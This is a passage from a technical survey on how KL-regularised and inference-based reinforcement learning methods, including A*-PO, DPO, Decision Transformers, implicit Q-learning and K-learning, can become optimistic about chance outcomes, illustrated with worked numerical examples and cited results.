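and the program adjusts the policy until the left side matches the right as closely as possible. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduces a method of this type called A*-PO. It first samples several answers to each prompt and estimates V as α times the logarithm of the average of exp(score/α). Since single scores enter the exponential, a noisy grader inflates the estimate, in the example from 0.56 to 0.86. However, V is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the least-squares fit averages the noise in r(y). A*-PO fits the policy to fresh samples from the current policy, for which an error in V cancels out of the expected update. The method therefore still favours A.

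Estimating V is difficult even with a perfect grader. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ. According to its error formula, an accurate estimate needs many more than exp(σ²/α²) samples per prompt, where exp(σ²/α²) is about 8,100 for σ = 0.3 and α = 0.1. The paper avoids estimating V by replacing scores with quantiles, for which Z has an exact formula.

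The result also depends on how often a method updates its reference policy. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the original A*-PO keeps the reference fixed, whereas Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with the current policy as the reference, so each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. With an updated reference, each round multiplies the odds of B by 27 if the method exponentiates single scores, but by 0.37 if it averages scores, in which case the policy settles on A.

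A developer who has to exponentiate scores can first grade each answer several times and average the results. In the example, ten gradings per answer are not enough, because B is still worth 0.62, slightly more than A. With twenty, B is worth 0.56.

### A reward model that may be wrong

Repeated grading doesn't help when the uncertainty is about which scores are right. Suppose a developer has two reward models, networks trained to predict human judgements, and considers each equally likely to be correct. Both score A at 0.6, but one scores B at 1 and the other at 0, so B's average score is 0.5.

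Another approach treats the identity of the correct reward model as a hidden variable and conditions on success. This gives B a value of 0.93, because the inference updates the probabilities of the reward models as well as the answer. Given B and success, the model that gives B a high reward has a 0.99995 probability of being correct, so the agent in effect assumes that the more favourable model is right.

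The error is larger when prompts share the same uncertainty. If one hidden fact decides B's score on ten prompts, and the program conditions on success at all ten, the value of B rises to 0.99 per prompt, because the penalty for assuming the fact is favourable, α log 2, applies once instead of ten times.

A single reward model with fixed errors causes a different problem. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so the policy can raise its score by reliably choosing overrated answers, even though they are no better. If the errors are normally distributed across the reference model's answers, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and are independent of true quality, weighting the answers by exp(r/α) raises the average error from 0 to σ²/α. With σ and α both equal to 0.1, the trained policy's average score overstates its quality by 0.1. Averaging inside the exponent can't correct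 this, because the scores don't vary between gradings. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that KL regularisation does not prevent this kind of over-optimisation when the training data cover only one good policy.

### Users and tools that reply at random

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run code or talk to customers. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat such a task as a Markov decision process. The state is the conversation so far, an action is everything the model writes before the next reply, and the user or tool supplies the reply. At the last turn, Q(s,a) is the final score. At earlier turns, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective follows the fixed-dynamics backup, which takes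 a soft maximum over what the model writes and is risk-neutral about the replies because it uses their ordinary expected value. Liu uses the same backup with discounting.

The formula for a single answer can be extended to whole dialogues by a shortcut that multiplies each dialogue's reference probability by exp(score/α) and rescales. When replies are random, this shortcut has the same fault as plain inference. Suppose an agent can answer from memory for a guaranteed score of 0.6, or query a tool that works half the time, scoring 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The reference model chooses each option half the time. At α = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

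| Dialogue | Reference policy | Tilted distribution | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.73 |
| Queries the tool, which works | 0.25 | 0.965 | 0.13 |
| Queries the tool, which fails | 0.25 | 0.00004 | 0.13 |

As in the bet, no policy can produce the tilted distribution, because half of all queries fail no matter how often the agent makes them. The formula α log Z gives 0.86 for this task, but the best any policy can achieve is 0.56.

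A good policy may have to fail in some ways more often than the reference policy. Suppose the reference model tries a certain plan 10% of the time, and the plan scores 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Everything else scores 0. The best policy at α = 0.1 almost always tries the plan, so runs in which the plan fails rise from 1% of the total to 10%. Under the tilted distribution, they fall to about five in a million.

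The difference also affects how much data training needs. When the transitions are deterministic, the best policy makes any trajectory at most exp(H/α) times as likely as the reference policy does, where H is the largest possible return. Data from the reference policy therefore always contain some examples of what the best policy does. Liu points out that this argument fails for random transitions, and proves a weaker guarantee. If an event has probability p under the best policy, it can be rarer under the reference policy by a factor that includes a power of p, and the exponent grows with H/α.

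Papers on language-model agents do not always state that they rely on a deterministic environment. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) defines its target as the tilted distribution over whole trajectories and proves that this equals the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The last step of the proof sets a KL divergence to zero, which requires a policy that can reproduce the target exactly. Such a policy exists when the environment's replies are deterministic, but generally not when they are random. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) normalises over whole multi-turn trajectories in the same way. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) explicitly assumes that the environment in software tasks responds deterministically, and requires the policy to give zero probability to any trajectory that the environment cannot produce. This assumption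 is reasonable for running a fixed program on fixed inputs, but less so for tests that depend on timing or a network.

The assumption is hardest to defend in conversation. *SDPO* (2025) trains social agents with a formula that tilts the joint distribution over conversation histories and replies, using a single normalising constant for all histories. But how often each history occurs also depends on the agent's partner, so a policy generally cannot match the tilted distribution.

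### What preference training does with a lucky dialogue

Some of these methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs in which a judge preferred one to the other. DPO treats α log(π/π₀) as an implicit score and trains the policy to give preferred outputs the higher one. Xiong and colleagues work out when this is valid for several turns. For the best policy, summing over the turns gives

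Σ α log(π*/π₀) = score − V(s_1) − Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')]).

The last sum measures luck, which is how much better the replies turned out than the agent could have expected. In the tool example, it is +0.5 when the tool works and −0.5 when it fails. V(s_1) cancels when both dialogues start from the same prompt, but the luck generally does not.

Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The code determines its output, so the luck term is zero and the method is exact. The method raised one model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on the GSM8K benchmark of school mathematics. They warn that when a person or another language model supplies the replies, the same loss is biased and cannot lead to the best policy. They suggest training a separate network to estimate V and using it to correct for luck, but leave this to future work.

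The bias differs from the optimism of the tilted distribution. DPO's implicit score depends only on what the agent wrote, so it is the same whether the tool worked or failed, and the loss averages over the judge's choices. Suppose the judge prefers one dialogue to another with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference in their scores, as the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the tool example, DPO then trains the agent to query the tool with probability 0.28, close to the correct 0.27. If all the scores and α are ten times larger, the correct probability doesn't change, but DPO gives 0.49. This is because the judge's preferences now mostly reflect which dialogue scored higher, not by how much, and each option scores higher about half the time. DPO would therefore favour a tool that worked 55% of the time despite its lower mean, as GRPO in pairs does.

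*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equation in order to score an agent's individual steps by comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's. Earlier work on deterministic tasks had interpreted α log(π*/π₀) as a reward. The paper shows that this interpretation fails when replies are random, but that the same quantity still equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. Q averages over the possible replies, so an action's advantage doesn't depend on which reply arrives. Summed over a dialogue, the advantages equal the final score minus the starting value and the luck in the replies, which makes them a fairer measure of the agent's choices than the score alone. In tests on five benchmarks with four families of models, this measure consistently did better than measures based on the model's confidence, and it beat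 reward models trained for the purpose.

Luck also makes ordinary policy-gradient training harder, although it doesn't make the objective risk-seeking. *RTPO* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole trajectory mixes the effect of one turn with the randomness that follows it. If the update is linear in the score, this randomness averages out over many runs and mainly slows learning. For regression, averaging is not generally enough. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that fitting a policy to exact optimal Q-values works even with random transitions, but that the final score of a sampled run cannot in general replace those values. The average final score depends on the later choices of the policy that generated the data, while optimal Q-values are based on the agent making better choices.

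### The adversary in the same formula

Other research interprets these objectives as cautious. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the expected return under the worst reward function in a certain set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend this result to KL penalties and other divergences. They also call the optimal value a certainty equivalent, so the same value seems to have both a risk-seeking and a pessimistic interpretation.

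In the adversarial reading, the agent chooses a policy π, and an imaginary opponent who can see it then lowers the reward of each action by an amount Δ(s,a). Negative amounts raise the reward. In every state the opponent must satisfy

Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Δ(s,a)/α) ≤ 1, summed over actions.

The opponent's most damaging choice is Δ = α log(π/π₀), which lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. Its average under π is α KL(π||π₀), so the KL penalty equals the largest loss the opponent can cause.

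When actions A and B have average scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and α = 0.1, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.73. The opponent lowers A's score by 0.038 and raises B's by 0.062, so both become 0.562, the optimal value. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference because the agent can no longer gain by switching between actions.

The apparent contradiction comes from comparing the optimal value with two different averages. The optimal value, 0.562, lies between the reference policy's average score of 0.550 and the trained policy's average score of 0.573. It is therefore an optimistic estimate of what the reference policy earns and a pessimistic estimate of what the trained policy earns. Both comparisons concern the agent's choice of actions, whereas the treatment of chance concerns outcomes that the environment determines.

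| Reading | The agent chooses | An opponent chooses | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of the reference policy | distribution of answers | nothing | scores |
| Adversarial reading of the KL penalty | policy | changes to rewards | transitions |
| Plain inference with random transitions | policy and imagined transitions | nothing | rewards |
| Risk-averse control | policy | imagined transitions | rewards |

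In the two-price formulation, the last two rows correspond to positive and negative transition prices.

Any KL penalty can be rewritten as an opponent, so the rewriting alone isn't evidence that an objective is cautious. Plain inference also subtracts a KL penalty for its imagined transitions, and that penalty can be rewritten in the same way. The resulting guarantee would apply to an agent whose outcomes followed the imagined transitions. In the bet from the first section, the guaranteed value at α = 1 would be 1.85, but the expected value under the real odds is 0.4. For a KL penalty on the policy, the guarantee applies to the actual agent, because it draws its actions from π.

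The guarantee is also narrow. If an answer has probability p under the reference policy, the opponent can lower its score by at most α log(1/p), and can approach this limit only by greatly raising the scores of other answers. For B in the example, the limit is 0.069. If the grader's score for B falls from its mean of 0.5 to 0, the drop far exceeds this limit, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The two papers disagree about whether the original reward is in the set the opponent can choose from. Eysenbach and Levine write that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is not robust with respect to the reward function it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to using entropy instead of a KL penalty. In the example, the average score plus the entropy bonus is 0.631, which is higher than the score of either answer, so it cannot be a guaranteed value under the original scores.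 Using the KL divergence from a uniform policy subtracts α log 2, which lowers the value to 0.562. The original scores then meet the opponent's condition, with Δ = 0. Both objectives have the same best policy and differ only in the guaranteed value.

Experiments give some support to the claim that regularised policies are robust to altered rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) trained soft actor-critic on deliberately distorted rewards and tested it on the true ones. On a simulated running robot, adding entropy regularisation improved the result, but too much made it worse.

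Robustness to changed dynamics requires more. Eysenbach and Levine prove a bound for it only when the agent trains on a different, pessimistic reward,

(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(p(·|s,a)),

where T is the number of steps and r must be positive. The logarithm heavily penalises rewards close to zero, which makes the agent cautious. The second term is the bonus for random transitions that causal entropy leaves out, and computing it generally requires some knowledge of the dynamics. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot learned to push an object to a goal and then met an obstacle that had not been there in training. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it.

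## Learning from high-return trajectories

Many learning methods do no explicit inference but still condition on success by selecting data. They collect recorded episodes, keep those with high returns, and train a policy to imitate the actions in them. This can cause the same optimism about chance.

Suppose a program has 1,000 recorded episodes of the bet. The agent played safe in 500 and earned 1 each time. It gambled in the other 500, winning 4 in 50 of them and nothing in the other 450. If the program imitates only the episodes that returned 4, every example is a gamble, so the policy always gambles and earns 0.4 on average. The filter discarded the 450 losses, which were the only evidence that gambling usually fails. A million episodes would give the same result, because the proportions would stay the same.

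Other ways of using the same 1,000 episodes lead to very different policies.

| What the program imitates | Probability of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes equally | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All episodes, weighted by exp(return) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| All episodes, weighted by return | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Episodes that returned at least 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Episodes that returned 4 | 1 | 0.40 |

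The exponential weights reproduce the posterior policy of plain inference at α = 1. Two of the other rules improve on the recorded behaviour, so whether imitating good episodes is risk-seeking depends on how the program turns returns into weights.

### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression learns by imitation in repeated rounds. In each round, the program records episodes with the current policy and fits a new policy to maximise the average of w Σ log π(a|s), where the weight w depends on the episode's return.

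If w is the return itself, an action's total weight is proportional to its average return multiplied by how often the policy took it. Lucky and unlucky results of the same action therefore average out before the program compares it with other actions. In the bet, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 0.4, so the policy settles on the safe action. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that return weighting reaches a globally optimal policy if the program represents the policy exactly.

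If w is exp(return/α), a single round gives the posterior policy, and repeated rounds converge to risk-seeking control, as the repeated M-projection does. The choice of weight can make a large difference. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) uses an example with three actions. The first pays a sure 1, the second pays 4 or 0 with equal chance, and the third pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second has the highest mean, 2. Starting from equal numbers of each action, one round of weighting by return gives the second action a probability of 0.50, while one round of exponential weighting at α = 1 gives the third a probability of 0.99.

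Exponential weights do have practical advantages. They are always positive, whereas a negative return cannot serve as a weight. Adding the same amount to every return also leaves the resulting policy unchanged. With return weights, adding 10 to every payoff in the bet changes the average weights to 11 and 10.4, so each round lowers the odds of gambling by only 5%.

### Yes-or-no success and return thresholds

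When success is a yes-or-no event and is the real goal, imitating successful episodes cannot lower the success rate. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this for random environments too. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data, Q(s,a) its chance of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) its chance before choosing. By Bayes' rule, the imitating policy is

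π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) Q(s,a)/V(s).

Its average Q in that state is E[Q²]/V, with the expectation taken over π₀'s actions. This average is at least V, because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. The relative gain over V is Var[Q]/V², which Russo calls the action-influence. Q already averages over chance, so a lucky outcome doesn't give an action more credit than its true success rate justifies.

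But the gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. Imitating the successes of a policy that chooses between them at random raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

The theorem also covers plain inference, but there its guarantee applies to the exponential utility, not the average return. When returns are graded, what the theorem guarantees depends on how success is defined.

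Russo defines success in a way that preserves the average return. The program scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. In the bet, this keeps all 50 wins and about a quarter of the safe episodes, which gives the same policy as return weighting.

Developers more often use a threshold. A moderate threshold can do better than Russo's labels, as the threshold of 1 does in the bet, because it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. But a threshold that only lucky episodes pass can make the policy worse. Russo simulates 100 actions, of which 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. The last averages 0.9 and usually returns close to that. As the threshold rises, the improvement first grows well beyond what Russo's labels achieve, then turns negative once the volatile actions are more likely to pass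 than the better one.

### Sequence models that take a target return

The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict an agent's next action from earlier states and actions and the return still to come. When it acts, a user specifies the desired return, usually a high one. An ideal version imitates the recorded episodes that achieved exactly this return. In the bet, it chooses the safe action if the target is 1 and the gamble if the target is 4.

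The related Trajectory Transformer also predicts states and rewards. It searches through predicted sequences and keeps those with the highest returns, but those returns may depend on favourable transitions that the agent cannot bring about.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on tasks with substantial randomness. In the simplest task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles with negative average rewards. One gamble averages −2.5 but gives exactly 1 half the time. The data come from an agent that picks each action equally often, so two-thirds of the episodes that returned 1 used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A policy that imitates those episodes gets an average reward of 2/3 − 2.5/3 = −0.17, however much data it has.

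The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data comes from a policy that always plays there, which can win when the opponent fails to block it. The third task is a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048 that gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, which learns deliberately low value estimates, and with their own correction, ESPER. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

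| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain, because its best score is only 0.2 according to the paper's text. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the 5 million recorded steps did not improve the model's performance.

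Paster and colleagues also prove when a target is reliably achievable. The posterior dynamics must equal the true ones, meaning that, given the states and actions so far, knowing that the episode reached the target doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. The return fails this test in the bet because every gamble that returned 4 was a win.

A driving experiment shows how hard it is to choose a target. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated a car following another vehicle. The leader is equally likely to brake hard at the last possible moment or speed away, and the follower cannot know which will happen. The follower earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. The data contain about 100,000 steps from drivers of varying aggressiveness.

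| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
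| Best driver in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the car crashed every time the leader braked, while with the safer target, the car was too cautious when the leader sped away. Villaflor and colleagues found a better value by trial and error, which is rarely possible before deployment.

Their results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are less clear. In an unfamiliar town, the Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92.0% of routes and the Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0%, while plain imitation completed 95.3%. But on a harder set of routes, the same Decision Transformer scored 63.4 and plain imitation scored 51.7. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and results varied widely between runs.

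Return conditioning can also fail for reasons other than chance. Rawat summarises a theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) that it finds optimal policies only if the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a unique best action. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explains that the standard method, unlike value-based methods, cannot outperform the best recorded trajectory, because it does not combine good parts of different ones.

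### Diffusion planners

A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory at once. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, while an estimate of the return guides it towards high returns. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) writes the resulting distribution, up to a constant, as p(τ) p(success|τ), which is the trajectory posterior of plain inference. If the planner generates states as well as actions, the guidance can make the plan look better by choosing favourable state transitions that the agent's actions may not produce.

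Banerjee and Schneider (2026) observed this in *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, in a task where a robot searches a grid for a hidden target with a noisy sensor. The same search path can succeed or fail depending on where the target is. A standard planner, trained to generate the robot's future knowledge together with its actions, produced plans in which the first look found the target, which gave the robot no reason to explore the rest of the grid.

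Their correction generates only actions, given the robot's current beliefs about each cell. It scores each action sequence by its average reward over possible target positions and sensor readings. In ten trials on an 8-by-8 grid, the corrected planner found the target with fewer measurements on average than a greedy search, a shallow tree search and two methods that learn from recorded data. The comparison leaves out the original planner, so the only evidence for that planner's optimism is a set of example plans.

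The correction is also limited because it scores a fixed sequence of actions, which leaves out the value of being able to react to what the sensor finds. Replanning after every measurement reduces this problem but does not remove it.

*DPDP* (2026) steers a diffusion planner with a separate policy and a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. This improved average returns on D4RL, a standard collection of tasks for learning from recorded data. Villaflor and colleagues describe D4RL as mainly deterministic, so the improvement is not evidence that the critic removes optimism about chance outcomes.

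### Language-model agents trained on successful runs

Developers often sample many runs from a language model, keep the successful ones, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo cites examples from reasoning, tool use and general post-training. This filter conditions on success, which can depend on chance factors outside the model, such as a customer's mood, a tool that sometimes fails or a market price.

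Russo's theorem implies that exactly imitating runs that pass a true yes-or-no test cannot lower the pass rate, even when replies are random. But filtering for the highest scores can lower the average score. The earlier example offered a choice between a sure 0.6 from memory and a tool that works half the time. If a developer keeps only runs that scored 1, the model learns to always query the tool, and its average score falls from 0.55 to 0.50.

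Keeping the best of several runs has a similar effect. Suppose a developer samples n runs of the bet from a policy that gambles half the time, imitates the one with the highest return, and repeats this over many batches. The resulting policy gambles with probability 0.23 for n = 4, 0.34 for n = 8 and 0.92 for n = 50. Increasing n first improves the policy, then makes it reckless, because a large batch nearly always contains a lucky win.

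This problem is an obvious concern in finance, where rewards are random and arrive late. *Trade-R1* (2026) studies language-model agents in markets and warns that training on outcomes alone can amplify spurious correlations. It proposes checking whether an agent's reasoning follows from the evidence it retrieved and agrees with its decision. This check can expose profitable trades made for no good reason, but it doesn't rule out bad gambles that are well argued.

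Filtered fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to luck. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), a model trained on 65,235 tool calls from 44 high-profit runs of a business-management task became much better at predicting such calls. When it had to continue 24 unfinished runs, it never beat the recorded result, and it stopped early in 17 because of malformed tags, misused tools or overlong outputs. These errors would have spoiled the result even if all the profits in the training data had come from skill.

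*AgentLens* (2026) calls a coding agent's run a "Lucky Pass" if it reaches a correct fix through a poor process, such as many blind retries. Such runs made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successes, depending on the model. A filter that checks only the final fix would keep these runs, and a model trained on them would learn the wasted steps. But the luck here comes mostly from the agent's own trial and error, which training can change, rather than from the environment's response.

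If a developer can restart a task from the same point, they can directly reduce the effect of luck by repeating it. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) tries several actions from the same state, continues each one several times, and trains on the action whose continuations succeed most often. With few repetitions, though, luck can still determine which action is selected. An action that succeeds 60% of the time passes all of four trials with probability 0.13. Among ten actions that each succeed half the time, the probability that at least one passes all four is 0.48.

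### Conditioning on what luck cannot change

ESPER keeps return conditioning but replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. A neural network first sorts the episodes into clusters. Training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state, since these would contain information about luck. ESPER then labels each episode with its cluster's average return and trains a Decision Transformer on these labels. In the bet, the ideal clusters are the safe episodes, labelled 1, and the gambles, labelled 0.4, so conditioning on the highest label produces the safe action.

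Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the dynamics, and that its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) add that ESPER accounts for luck in the next state but not in the rewards. ESPER also merges different behaviours that have the same average return. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the policy for that return may mix the two.

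Yang and colleagues condition the policy on a learned summary z of the rest of the episode. They require that z give no information about the next reward or next state once the history and current action are known. A second network estimates the average return for each z. To act, the program draws many values of z and uses the one with the highest estimate. In their example, one action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100, and another always gives a reward of 10. An ordinary return-conditioned policy with a target of 100 picks the first action, although its mean reward is 1, while their method picks the second.

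Limiting how much z reveals about the future would not work as well, because a limit strict enough to exclude luck would also remove information about the agent's actions. The more precise requirement is harder to enforce. The program approximates it with a penalty and another trained network, so z can still contain some information about luck. The method also has difficulty combining good parts of different trajectories.

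### Separate models of the agent and the world

Villaflor and colleagues train one model to predict the agent's actions and another to predict the world's response. Each model has a small set of discrete codes, which may come to represent driving styles in the action model and the behaviour of other cars in the world model. The planner tries every combination of codes, at most 256 in their experiments, and chooses the agent's code with the highest worst-case return.

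In the braking task, this planner averaged 78.5 without a crash, almost matching the best recorded driver. In the unfamiliar CARLA town, it completed 96.3% of routes, only slightly more than plain imitation did.

The planner avoids optimism by assuming the worst of the predicted futures, so it ignores their probabilities. If the gamble won 99% of the time, its mean would be 3.96, but a worst-case planner would still take the sure 1. The separation may also be incomplete. The network that assigns the agent's code sees the whole trajectory, including the environment's transitions, and Yang and colleagues point out that such codes can still encode chance events that the policy cannot reproduce.

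### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, treat actions and chance differently within a value-based method. They want to estimate the value of the best recorded action in each state without evaluating actions that never appear in the data. They use an expectile, which is the number m that minimises the average squared error when values above m have weight τ and values below m have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible value.

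A careless version would take an upper expectile of the observed targets, r + V(s'). Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a large target may only reflect a "lucky" sample that happened to reach a good state. In the bet at τ = 0.9, the gamble's expectile m satisfies 0.9 × 0.1 × (4 − m) = 0.1 × 0.9 × m, which gives m = 2, so this version ranks the gamble above the sure 1.

Implicit Q-learning separates the two sources of variation:

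- V(s) is an upper expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions.
- Q(s,a) is the ordinary mean of r + V(s') over the recorded next states, with V(s') discounted if the task requires it.

The gamble now has Q = 0.4 and the safe action has Q = 1. If both actions appear equally often, V is 0.94 at τ = 0.9 and approaches 1 as τ rises. The method weights V toward the action with the higher Q, but each Q is still an average over what happens after that action.

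The program obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). At α = 1, this policy gambles with probability 0.35, the same as under the fixed-dynamics backup. Weighting the same episodes by exp(return) instead gives a probability of 0.70.

It also combines parts of different trajectories, since V(s') can draw on any recorded episode that passed through s'. In Villaflor and colleagues' tests in an unfamiliar CARLA town, it completed 99.0% of routes, more than any of the sequence models. On the harder routes it scored 66.5, slightly below their planner and a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target.

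The separation depends on an accurate estimate of Q. In a large task, the data may contain each state-action pair only once, so the network has to average outcomes across similar pairs. If it memorises individual outcomes instead, a lucky transition raises Q, and the upper expectile carries the error into V. Implicit Q-learning trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, which offsets some of this overestimation.

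The method cannot discover actions that are missing from the data. Removing optimism about chance also does not guarantee good performance. In Banerjee and Schneider's search task, implicit Q-learning failed to find the target, which they attribute to its inability to represent several equally good ways of searching.

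## Risk-seeking on purpose in exploration and search

In the bet, the gamble has a one-in-ten chance of winning each time the agent plays it. Suppose instead that the agent finds an unfamiliar machine. One machine in ten pays 4 on every play, and the rest never pay. The first play has the same odds and average payoff (0.4) as the gamble, but the agent also learns which kind of machine it has found.

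Over ten rounds, an agent that always plays safe earns 10, and one that always gambles earns 4 on average. An agent that tries the machine once, and goes back to the safe action if it doesn't pay, earns 12.1 on average. It earns an average of 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 in each of the other nine. Trying the machine once earns more on average than always playing safe whenever the task has more than three rounds.

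At α = 1, exponential utility values the gamble and the untried machine equally, at 1.85. One play of the machine replaces this estimate with the true value, 4 or 0, but the gamble stays overvalued however often it is played. Uncertainty about the machine is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance, while uncertainty about the gamble is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips narrow down the coin's bias, but each flip stays as random as before.

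Most actions involve both uncertainty about the mean reward and randomness in each reward. Suppose an action's rewards are normally distributed with variance σ² and an unknown mean. After n tries, the agent's belief about the mean has a variance of about σ²/n. Applying exponential utility to that belief adds a bonus of about σ²/(2αn), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. If exponential utility is applied to the next reward instead, the bonus never falls below σ²/(2α), however many times the agent tries the action.

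An agent benefits from optimism about what it doesn't know only if it sees the results of its trials, has time to use them and can survive the bad ones. The developer with two rival reward models did not meet the first condition, because nothing in the training showed which model was right.

### One unknown action among many

Soft Q-learning is risk-neutral toward both chance and the agent's own ignorance. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) makes neutrality toward ignorance its main criticism of the inference framework that Levine surveys. The framework's optimality variables depend on the rewards the agent currently expects, so the resulting "posterior" is not closely related to the probability, given the data, that an action is the best one.

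Problem 1 in the paper has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. The paper scores each method by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

| Method | Average regret on Problem 1 |
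|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | at least linear growth with N |

The Bayes-optimal policy tries action 2 immediately. If the reward is −2, the agent loses 3 compared with taking action 1. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its average loss is 1.5. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, so it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it learns the action's reward. The agent loses 1 on average from the delay if action 2 is good and 3 from the trial if it is bad, so its average loss is 2.

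Soft Q-learning uses only the expected reward of action 2, which is 0, lower than that of any other action. K-learning, the method from O'Donoghue's 2018 paper, instead uses the certainty equivalent over the agent's beliefs, α log(½ exp(2/α) + ½ exp(−2/α)). If there are 100 actions and we ignore the slight differences between the known ones, the probabilities of trying action 2 in the first round are as follows.

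| Temperature α | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.00007 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 |

Lowering the temperature makes soft Q-learning almost certain to miss the better action and K-learning almost certain to find it. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that soft methods perform very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Their criticism is compatible with the earlier one, since an inference method can be too optimistic about random outcomes and still not explore to reduce its uncertainty about the environment.

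### Deriving K-learning's backup

Let Q*(s,a) be the value of an action under the best policy for the true environment. The agent doesn't know the environment, so under its beliefs Q* is a random quantity with certainty equivalent

C(s,a) = α log E[exp(Q*(s,a)/α)].

This expectation runs over possible environments, whereas the one in the optimistic backup runs over next states. The ordinary recursion for the optimal value is

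Q*(s,a) = μ(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) max Q*(s',a'),

where μ is the unknown mean reward, the sum runs over next states and the maximum over actions. Suppose for now that the agent knows the transition probabilities p. An upper bound on C then follows by treating the parts in turn.

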